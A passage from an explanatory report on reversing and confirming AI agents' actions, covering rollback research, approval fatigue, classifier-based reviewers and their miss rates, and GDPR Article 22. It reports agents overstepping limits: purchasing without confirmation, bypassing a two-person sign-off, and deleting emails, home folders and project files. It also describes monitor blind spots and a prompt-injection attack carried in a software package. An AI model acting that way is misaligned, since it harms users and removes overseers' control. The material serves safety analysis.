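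None of this would have started automatically in the energy case, because all four of the agent's tool calls succeeded. RAC lets developers add a prompt that checks for errors of meaning, but it would have to detect the old reference number. Otherwise a person has to trigger the process, and the customer is the most likely to notice the error. Companies currently have little to trigger. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) surveyed 38 harnesses and similar systems in everyday use and found that none compensates for an agent's external effects.

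### Rolling back the context and rolling back the world

Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's context from the world it has changed, and apply this distinction to users who change their minds halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has researched venues, booked an indoor dinner and started on the menu when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. Starting again would waste the research, but carrying on would leave the wrong booking in place.

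Their algorithm, the Revision Absorber, looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. If that is step *i*, the agent keeps its context up to step *i* − 1, undoes or compensates for what followed, and plans again from there. The aim is to minimise:

cost = *C*(compensation) + *C*(abandoned work)

Going back further than *i* − 1 discards good work, and not going back that far leaves the conflicting action in place. Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to *i* − 1 minimizes the total loss, provided that neither kind of loss decreases as the agent goes further back. They also point out that no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for a conflicting action, or fully satisfy the new instruction if that action was irreversible. A better model doesn't change these limits, but a booking service can change them by allowing cancellation.

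The Absorber algorithm was tested with simulated tools in 1,008 runs, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 5. The Absorber averaged 3.07 and a full restart 3.17, a difference too small to be reliable. The Absorber's main advantage over a restart was that it saved work, discarding 0.78 completed actions per run compared with 11.41. Its results were modestly better than those from carrying on with the new instruction without undoing anything, which averaged 2.78.

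Zhai and colleagues say that the harness can always roll back the context, which is true within one conversation. But some agents also keep memories for months, and a false conclusion can remain in those memories after the harness has trimmed the conversation that produced it. If the energy agent had saved a note that this customer doesn't pay, reopening the account would not remove the note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works on such agents and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on recovering from errors in it.

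### AgentRewind

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, restore the context and the files together. Each time the model is about to make a decision, their system saves a checkpoint:

*dₜ* = (*cₜ*, *sₜ*)

Here *cₜ* is the agent's context at step *t* and *sₜ* is the state of its working folder. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier checkpoint and write itself a short note on what went wrong. The system then restores the context and folder from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context.

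In one task, an agent had to repair a software library and catalogue its test files, six of which were deliberately broken. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which replaced the broken files with valid ones. An agent that carried on made new broken files whose contents didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the files back but lost its repairs to the library. It failed 26 times, in this way or others. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

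Across 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 62.2% without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. Rewinding only the conversation context, and not the files, lowered success to 43.9%, which is worse than not rewinding at all. The restored context described the files as they had been at the checkpoint, while the files on disk still contained the later changes. Rewinding the files without the context gave 65.9%, and leaving out the note gave 51.2%.

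After each attempt in these tests, a checking program showed the agents which requirement they had failed. A company may not be able to provide such a check, and the energy agent had no sign that it had failed. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't reverse a network request or a payment. It reads the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again, so a payment made in those steps isn't repeated. But if the agent paid after the checkpoint, it may pay again on the new attempt unless its note records the payment or an idempotency key blocks the repeat.

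### When undo erases a colleague's work

The files in AgentRewind's tests belonged to one agent. In an office, other people keep working after an agent makes a mistake, and Waghmare and Sufi tested how undoing the mistake affects that later work. They had an agent edit a small text file, sometimes followed by a colleague's edit, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's changes.

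| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone, colleague's work kept | File left alone, colleague's work kept |

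Each result held for all four versions of the file, which differed in their characters and line endings. So restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any. Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but also leaves the agent's mistake, so a person still has to correct it. In other cases, the system could not save a copy beforehand, and it did not apply the agent's edit.

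Undoing a commit, Git's term for a saved set of changes, can go wrong even though Git keeps a history. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool make a commit and then reversed it with the documented command. This worked for an ordinary commit. When the developer was in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge. A developer who then committed again would create an ordinary commit with no link to the other line of work. If a colleague had added a commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's there, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. A check that blocked the command unless the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this second problem.

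They also tested a tool that unstages changes, meaning it removes them from the list for the next commit. Staging the file again reversed this if the developer had staged everything. If the developer had kept editing after staging, it staged the newer version instead.

The clearest warning came from the tests on SQLite, a small database program. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo command deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. When no one had added a row, deleting an ordinary table fully restored the database, but deleting a table with automatic row numbering left an empty internal table behind.

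When the agent changed existing data, the tool committed the change before it returned, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. A conditional update worked better. It restored the old value only if the row still contained what the agent had written. This reversed the agent's change when nobody else had edited the data and when someone had edited a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, the update left the newer value in place. The energy company could use this method on the status field alone, which would reopen the account without erasing a new address.

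Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about undo, and no colleague edited anything while a rollback was running. The results therefore show ways undo fails, but not how often.

### Closing a browser tab

The same tool call can also be harmless on one website and destructive on another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unfinished drafts and tried to get the text back, with these results:

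| How the page kept the draft | Open the page again | Restore the closed tab |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Lost | Recovered in Chromium and Firefox, lost in Safari |
| Text box, saved for that tab only | Lost | Recovered in Chromium and Firefox, lost in Safari |
| Text box, saved in the browser after every change | Recovered | Recovered |
| Text box, saved after the first edit only | First edit recovered | Full draft in Chromium and Firefox, first edit in Safari |
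| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Lost | Lost |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox recovered the full draft only where the page had saved every change, and starting with a fresh browser profile recovered nothing. The researchers operated Safari with desktop commands that imitated manual use and the other two through automation, so the choice of browser may not fully explain the difference between Safari and the others. Whatever the cause, an agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab can't know whether the user will get the draft back.

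### Undo in coding agents

Users of coding agents have run into the same problems. Hapuarachchi describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. A user of another agent, Kilo Code, found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the sub-agents to which it had given parts of the job.

According to Aider's *Git integration* page, the program commits a user's pending changes separately before it edits a file, which protects the work the user has already done. Work done afterwards is harder to protect. In Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, returning to a checkpoint erases any changes the user has since made by hand to files saved in that checkpoint. Kiro also doesn't track changes the agent makes through shell commands or outside tools, so returning to a checkpoint may not undo them.

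It is difficult to undo all of an agent's changes without also undoing the user's. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent, OpenDev, that keeps two kinds of record. A log covers only the file changes the agent makes through its own tools, while a hidden Git repository stores a snapshot of the project at each step that modifies files. The snapshots catch changes that the log misses, but OpenDev's undo command restores every file that differs from the snapshot, presumably including files the user has edited since. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent takes a similar snapshot each time the user gives it a new prompt.

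Undo features can themselves have bugs. In *Critical Data Loss Bug*, a thread on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a Cursor team member confirmed that undo was deleting some users' files instead of reverting them. Until a fix was ready, users were advised to make frequent Git commits before using undo.

### What a claim of "undo" has to specify

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that the existence of an undo command does not justify letting an agent act alone. To their three requirements for exact restoration, they add a tested route and protection of later work. Suppose the energy company tells its customers that it can reverse any account closure within 30 days. To support that, it would have to show:

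- **Saved state.** The backup contains everything the closure changed, including any notes in the agent's memory.
- **Authority.** The staff on duty may write the old values back without another organisation's permission.
- **A tested route.** Somebody has carried out the reversal on accounts like this one, including accounts with unusual features such as a tariff change in progress.
- **Protection of later work.** The reversal keeps whatever the customer or other staff have changed since, or stops and asks a person.
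- **No outside observers.** Nobody beyond the company has received the closure or acted on it.

The company could meet the first four with careful engineering, but the metering contractor's overnight job would cut the real limit for many accounts from 30 days to a few hours. For the default report, the company can honestly promise only to request a correction and pay for the losses.

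## Asking a person before a risky action

The best time to question a default report is before the agent sends it, because a lender who has seen it can't be made to forget it. A confirmation prompt stops the agent at that point, shows a person the step it is about to take and waits for an answer. This requires no backup, compensating action or help from the credit agency, and if the step is irreversible, it is the last chance to stop it.

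The person who set a task knows what they meant by it, and the agent can't look that up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from incidents with the company's coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. In both cases, the user could have clarified the request with a short answer if the agent had asked.

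The energy agent made a different kind of mistake. It understood its instructions but misread the payment record. A billing clerk who sees only "Report default for this account?" knows nothing about the customer and will probably trust the agent. If the prompt also showed three payments of the right amount under an old reference number, the clerk could catch the error in seconds. People can usually correct a misunderstood instruction from memory, but to correct a misread fact they need the prompt to show them the evidence.

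### When a question is worth its cost

Every prompt costs something, since a person has to stop, read it and answer. The following calculation is an illustration with invented figures. Let *p* be the chance that an action is a mistake and *L* the loss it would cause. Someone can recover a share *r* of that loss, at a cost *k*. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected cost is:

*p* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*]

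A reviewer who catches a share *q* of mistakes saves that share of the expected cost. If an interruption costs *c*, the agent should therefore ask when:

*q* × *p* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *k*] > *c*

Suppose an agent is about to delete data worth $10,000. The deletion has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the reviewer catches half of all mistakes, and interrupting the reviewer costs $1.

| | Recoverable share (*r*) | Recovery cost (*k*) | Cost if the deletion is wrong | Value of asking |
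|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a snapshot | 99% | $20 | $120 | $0.60 |
| Without a snapshot | 0% | $0 | $10,000 | $50 |

The command is the same in both rows, but only the deletion without a snapshot needs a prompt. A harness that checks only the command can't distinguish the two cases. The snapshot is also the better safeguard, since it alone reduces the expected cost from $100 to $1.20, while a prompt alone reduces it to $50.

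The formula leaves out the harm done when a reviewer refuses a correct action, and nobody knows *p* exactly. The result also depends on whose losses are included in *L*. A company that counts only its own losses will ask too rarely. For example, a wrongful default report costs the energy company little, but it may cost the customer thousands of pounds in more expensive borrowing.

### Approval fatigue

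The assumption that a person catches half of all mistakes is generous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the research firm running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

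These testers had nothing of their own to lose in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than people guarding their own data. The testers who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the decline. Even so, 17% is a poor result for a fresh reviewer and a clearly dangerous command.

In the illustration, the fewer mistakes the reviewer catches (a lower *q*), the larger an unrecoverable loss must be to justify asking. The smallest such loss is $200 if the reviewer catches 50% of mistakes, about $590 at 17%, and $2,000 at 5%.

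Needless prompts also make the useful ones less effective. Suppose the agent asks about 50 deletions with snapshots and then about the one without. Even if the reviewer keeps catching 17% of bad deletions throughout the first 50, those questions save only $10.20 and cost $50 in interruptions. If they tire the reviewer and the catch rate falls to 5%, the last question is worth $5 instead of $17.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. But they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people object when they can understand what the agent is proposing.

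Many users turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

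Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how users' habits changed with experience, using data from before auto mode became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

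Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening. The new strategy is reasonable for a long coding job, where a user can see problems develop, but nobody can interrupt an email that takes a fraction of a second to send. The interruption rate is also a poor measure of prevented harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

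### How current products decide when to ask

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to fatigue by sending most of the questions to a second AI model. Anthropic calls its version auto mode. In August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and Anthropic's documentation now gives it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. With some exceptions, each action goes through these steps:

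1. If the user or their company has written a rule that allows the action, forbids it or requires a question, that rule decides.
2. If the action only reads files, or edits files in the project folder, it goes ahead.
3. Otherwise a classifier, a separate model that judges actions, allows or blocks it.

By default, the classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and actions that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the harness checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user starts getting permission prompts again.

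Users can also approve a blocked action in conversation, but they have to be specific. For example, to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, the user has to name the branch, not just say "You can force-push."

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval depending on where an action would take place. OpenAI's documentation describes a setting in which Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. The user gives this approval by default but can delegate the decision to a reviewing agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer sees the request and a short transcript of the work. If it refuses, Codex must find a safer route or ask the user. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again.

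*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

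According to Zhong and colleagues, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, by default asks the user before its built-in tools write to project files and confines those tools to the project. It checks shell commands against 75 written rules.

Where an action takes place is only a rough guide to its risk. Codex doesn't send deletions inside the sandbox to its reviewer, even if no other copy of the file exists. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent discarded uncommitted work in a project where it could write freely. In the formula, a sandbox limits the size of *L* but doesn't change *r*.

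OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, work across a user's email, shopping and other accounts. *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what a dot can do alone and can pause it at any time. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. Purchases get a stricter check. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The prompt gives the buyer nearly all the information needed to spot a mistake. OpenAI intends to let users delegate more of the purchasing process over time.

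An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, was supposed to ask before any purchase, email or other significant step. In February 2025, NZ Herald published an account of Operator making a purchase without asking, and OpenAI said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". This safeguard relied on the model to request confirmation. A payment system that requires a fingerprint for every charge would block an unapproved purchase even if the model didn't ask.

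### What the reviewing models miss

Companies have published more about how often these reviewers fail than about how often people do. The tests differ so much that their results don't form a ranking:

| Test | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Claude Code's auto mode | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Auto mode, earlier version | 17% |
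| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Auto mode, earlier version | 5.7% |
| Artificial cases of an agent going too far | Codex's Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Artificial attacks through instructions hidden in content the agent reads | Codex's Auto-review | 0.7% |

Needless refusals are rare. The earlier version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff that should have gone through. Codex's reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved, and some of those refusals may have been right.

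Anthropic could have missed fewer risky actions by accepting more interruptions. Its classifier works in two stages, a quick filter and then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of real risky actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic therefore chose a confirmation threshold, although users see only a setting called "auto".

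In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. The person who gave the instruction can best correct such errors, because they know what they meant.

The tester study seems to be evidence against asking a person as well as using a classifier, but it measured only whether people notice danger in a line of code. The commands it inserted had nothing to do with any instruction the tester had given, so it doesn't show how well people would answer "Did you mean the branches on the server?" Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. At those rates, if the illustration's $10,000 deletion had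 no snapshot and had already passed the classifier, also asking a person would save only about 57 cents, less than the cost of the interruption.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

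Outsiders are less convinced. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour but wants more independent tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises one. Across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about running computer systems, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. A test built from ambiguous cases will produce more misses than everyday use, but those cases are where users most need to be asked.

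### How approvals fail in practice

Hapuarachchi found 22 public reports of people relying on approval or interruption in real work with agents. Stepping in this way completely rescued the run in seven cases and failed in nine, and the rest were in between or unclear. Most such reports come from sites where users go to complain about faults, so the individual cases are more useful than the counts, which are a poor guide to how often approval works.

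In one case, a user asked Gemini CLI to set up a new project. A package installation got stuck, the user clicked "allow always", and the agent then ran `rm -rf`, which deletes folders and everything in them, on the user's home folders. The user presumably meant to approve installations, but the permission also allowed the deletion.

Other products have offered similarly broad permissions. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex approval prompt for replacing one word in one file. One option turns off all future prompts for `sed -i`, a command that can also rewrite other files. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One user had pre-approved a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its checks turned off. Claude Code's auto mode now suspends such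 broad rules while it is running.

An agent can also lose the instruction to ask for approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, mistakenly deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting. By Yue's account, the inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the conversation, replacing older messages with a summary, and the instruction was lost.

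Zhong and colleagues counted 28 reports in which compaction removed an instruction, and they note that a better model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. Anthropic warns of the same problem in auto mode, where if a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes only while that message stays in the conversation. For a firm guarantee, the company advises writing a deny rule, which the harness stores separately and applies in every mode.

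In the third case, Wang and colleagues recount that Amazon's Kiro was assigned to fix a bug in 2025 and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the two-person sign-off required for changes to live systems and took an Amazon Web Services product offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon disputed that AI was to blame. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool.

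Amazon's explanation may well be right, but it doesn't make the approval process look any better. A two-person rule works because two people look at the change. If the system treats an agent as the engineer whose access it uses, the agent also gets any exemptions that engineer has, and its change may reach the live system before anyone has looked at it. An agent with its own identity and fewer permissions would have had to wait for someone to review the change. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks Claude from approving its own code changes or merging changes that no human has approved.

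### Better questions and firmer limits

The simplest remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface are irreversible, so a system that could identify those actions would rarely need to interrupt anyone. The remaining prompts should describe effects rather than commands, as in "Delete 412 files, 3 of which have no other copy", so that a reviewer has something to object to.

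Another option is to ask the person to approve a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a proposal, and it normally can't edit the source files until the user approves. The user can let it carry on alone, check each edit or send it back for more planning. The user therefore reviews the work while they can still change the whole approach. But a plan describes the work in general terms, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved "Close accounts with three missed payments" without protecting the energy customer.

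A budget limits the damage even if nobody notices a mistake. With the illustration's figures, losses under $200 aren't worth a prompt, so a company could let an agent spend up to $200 per task without asking. The limit has to apply to the total, or the agent could make ten payments of $190. Hua and colleagues write such rules in a form that a program can check. Their rules include a list of approved merchants, a cap on each payment, and limits on total spending and on the number of actions. In their system, a user who spots a broken rule files a claim, and an independent verifier checks it against the agent's records. If the verifier confirms the violation, an automated contract pays the user from a deposit the agent's provider made beforehand. A harness could also apply these rules before each payment.

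The firmest limits are set in advance rather than left to someone's judgement at the time. Willison describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals the user's data. A person or classifier shown only the command has no obvious reason to refuse it, so Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. OpenAI restricts its own use of Codex in this way, with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

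Users may also turn these rules off when they get in the way. A Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' study turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Rules that match the text of a command are also easy to get around, because blocking `rm` doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the same file. A limit on the account or password that the agent uses is harder to evade, because it applies however the agent phrases the request.

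The energy company could give the agent a login that can prepare default reports but not submit them. A clerk would submit each one after seeing the payment history and any unmatched payments. The agent could still issue refunds and send routine reminders without asking. The company could also check with the customer before reporting anything, since the customer has the bank statements and is the person most likely to know that the payments were made.

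## Article 22 of the GDPR and actions taken by agents

The engineering does not require the energy company to check with its customer before it reports a default. Cordon, for instance, releases a task that fits the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy, and the company controls all three. The customer's interests count only if the company writes them into the policy. The company also controls the backup, the refund system and the approval of any correction at the credit agency, while the customer bears most of the loss. A legal right would let the customer demand a review, and would let a regulator or court step in if the company refused.

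In the EU, the main right of this kind comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Its drafters had systems such as automatic credit checks in mind, so applying it to agents takes some interpretation.

### What Article 22 provides

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), treats this right as a general prohibition. It held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, that a company can breach the rule even if nobody objects. This helps people who never learn that an agent has acted on their account.

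The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may take such a decision if:

- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions has to secure the same rights, as the CJEU held in SCHUFA. Tighter limits apply to health data and other sensitive information. If the energy company keeps a note that a customer depends on medical equipment, its agent can't base a closure on that note without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

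### Credit scores and the Court of Justice

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a negative assessment of a consumer, called OQ in the judgment, and the lender then refused OQ a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ believed were wrong. SCHUFA revealed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

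As Verfassungsblog (2023) explained, refusing credit clearly falls under Article 22 and a computer clearly produced the scores, so the difficult question was whether a score is itself a decision. The CJEU held that it is when a lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Had the CJEU ruled otherwise, the bank would have been responsible for the final decision without being able to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have had no duty to do so.

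The next major case concerned that explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2025) reports that a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although CK had a good credit score. In February 2025 the CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company believes a full answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

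The words "actually applied" matter for agents. A language model will readily explain its reasoning if asked, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explanation need not be true. The harness's log is better evidence of what the agent did. In the energy case, it would show that the agent searched for payments under the current reference number and found none for three months. A customer who learned that would know exactly what to dispute.

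Regulators have since applied SCHUFA to a case involving an energy supplier. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the energy provider Unsere Wasserkraft rejected a consumer because of an automated score from the credit agency KSV1870. In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority ruled that the scoring breached Article 22. It barred KSV1870 from scoring that consumer for automated decisions without their consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

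A case that reached the CJEU in 2025 concerns how serious an effect has to be for Article 22 to apply. MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach* (2025) reports that an Austrian consumer association sued the retailer Universal Versand for automatically refusing some customers the option to pay later or in instalments. Those customers could still buy the goods by paying at once. If the Court decides that losing this option is a significant effect, Article 22 could also cover many smaller actions by agents.

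### Is a tool call a decision?

The energy company is British, but assume for now that EU law applies to it. A tool call is a technical unit and a decision is a legal one, so the two needn't match. One call could close 300 accounts, which would be 300 decisions, while several calls may carry out a single decision. On a reasonable reading of the case law, the agent's four calls come out like this:

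| Tool call | Is it a decision about the customer? | Is the effect legal or similarly significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the account to "closed" | Yes, it ends the customer's supply contract | Yes, ending a contract is a legal effect |
| Charge £40 | Yes, though it follows from the closure | Arguably, since it enforces a debt, but the sum is small |
| Email the customer | No, it announces a decision | Not by itself |
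| Report a default | Probably, since it labels the customer a defaulter | Probably, since it can affect borrowing for up to six years |

The closure itself can count as the decision. The agent's misreading caused everything that followed, but the company controls the whole chain and can explain it, so it hardly matters here which step counts.

The default report is harder to classify, because its effect depends on other organisations. The credit agency uses the report to calculate a score, and a bank uses the score to refuse a loan. Under SCHUFA, the score is a decision if the bank relies on it heavily. The report may also be a decision if a recent default nearly always leads to refusal, but a single entry among many might not determine the result. The customer doesn't have to show that the report is a decision to get the entry corrected, because the GDPR separately requires companies to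 keep personal data accurate.

Accidents fit Article 22 less well. Suppose the energy company asks its agent to remove duplicate records and the agent deletes a genuine customer's account. The customer may suffer just as much, but the agent hasn't judged them. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory introduction, describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, but also states that a decision "may include a measure". The CJEU relied on those last words to interpret "decision" broadly. The customer could therefore argue that deletion is a measure that significantly affects them. The company would answer that an accident isn't a decision, and for a pure accident that argument seems stronger. If courts agree, people harmed by an agent's accidents will have fewer rights than people it has wrongly assessed.

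*Agentic artificial intelligence*, published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, similarly treats some automated actions, such as sending an email that reveals personal data, as outside Article 22 but still a risk to people's rights. The AEPD tells companies to manage the risk of such actions and to plan for their reversal when designing the system.

### When a click counts as human involvement

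If a clerk approves the closure, the company can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated. According to the AEPD, such a reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, the training to assess it, and freedom from pressure to agree. They also need the relevant information, suitable tools and enough time for each decision.

Suppose a clerk has half an hour to approve 300 account closures, or six seconds for each, and sees only the line "Close account: three missed payments". The clerk has the authority to refuse a closure but lacks the time and information to judge it, so the decision is still effectively automated. If the clerk could see the payment history and any unmatched payments, and had a few minutes for each account, the company would have a much better case that the decision was not solely automated. Anthropic's study of approval prompts suggests that a record of clicks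 is, on its own, weak evidence of human review.

Writing the policy doesn't count as human involvement in an individual decision. A manager may have decided that the company will close any account with three missed payments, but nobody considered whether this customer had missed any. A second AI model doesn't count either, so a company that replaced its clerks with a classifier like Anthropic's would be taking solely automated decisions. It might face stricter legal duties even if it made fewer mistakes.

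If a clerk studies the evidence properly and still closes the wrong account, the decision falls outside Article 22, and the customer loses the right to contest it under that article. The customer can still demand a correction or complain to the regulator, but the harm is the same as if no one had reviewed the case. The right is also hard to use because it depends on how the company organised its work, and a customer who sees only the email can't tell whether a clerk spent five minutes on the account or none.

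In SCHUFA, the CJEU looked at how strongly the bank relied on the score in practice. The customer can therefore argue that Article 22 still covers the closure if the clerk approves whatever the agent proposes. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that the clerk does this, since most of the proposed closures may be right.

Companies may also use the reviewer as a scapegoat. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, cite a warning by the legal scholar Fink that human overseers can become a "liability sponge" for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. The AEPD likewise says that a supervisor's duties don't replace the company's duty to choose and design its systems carefully.

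### The contract exception and the Digital Omnibus

The energy company would probably argue that it had to close the account to perform the supply contract. The customer could reply that full automation wasn't necessary, because a clerk could have checked the account. The customer had also paid every bill, so the company had no reason to close the account.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would have defeated the first reply by letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have taken the same decision. It would also have reworded Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may take them. The second reply would still have held, and people would have kept the rights to human intervention and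 to contest decisions.

A compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the change in early 2026. Neither that negotiating draft nor the Commission's proposal is binding. The existing wording applies unless Parliament and the Council adopt an amendment, so companies that deploy agents now can't rely on the looser test.

### Who answers for the agent

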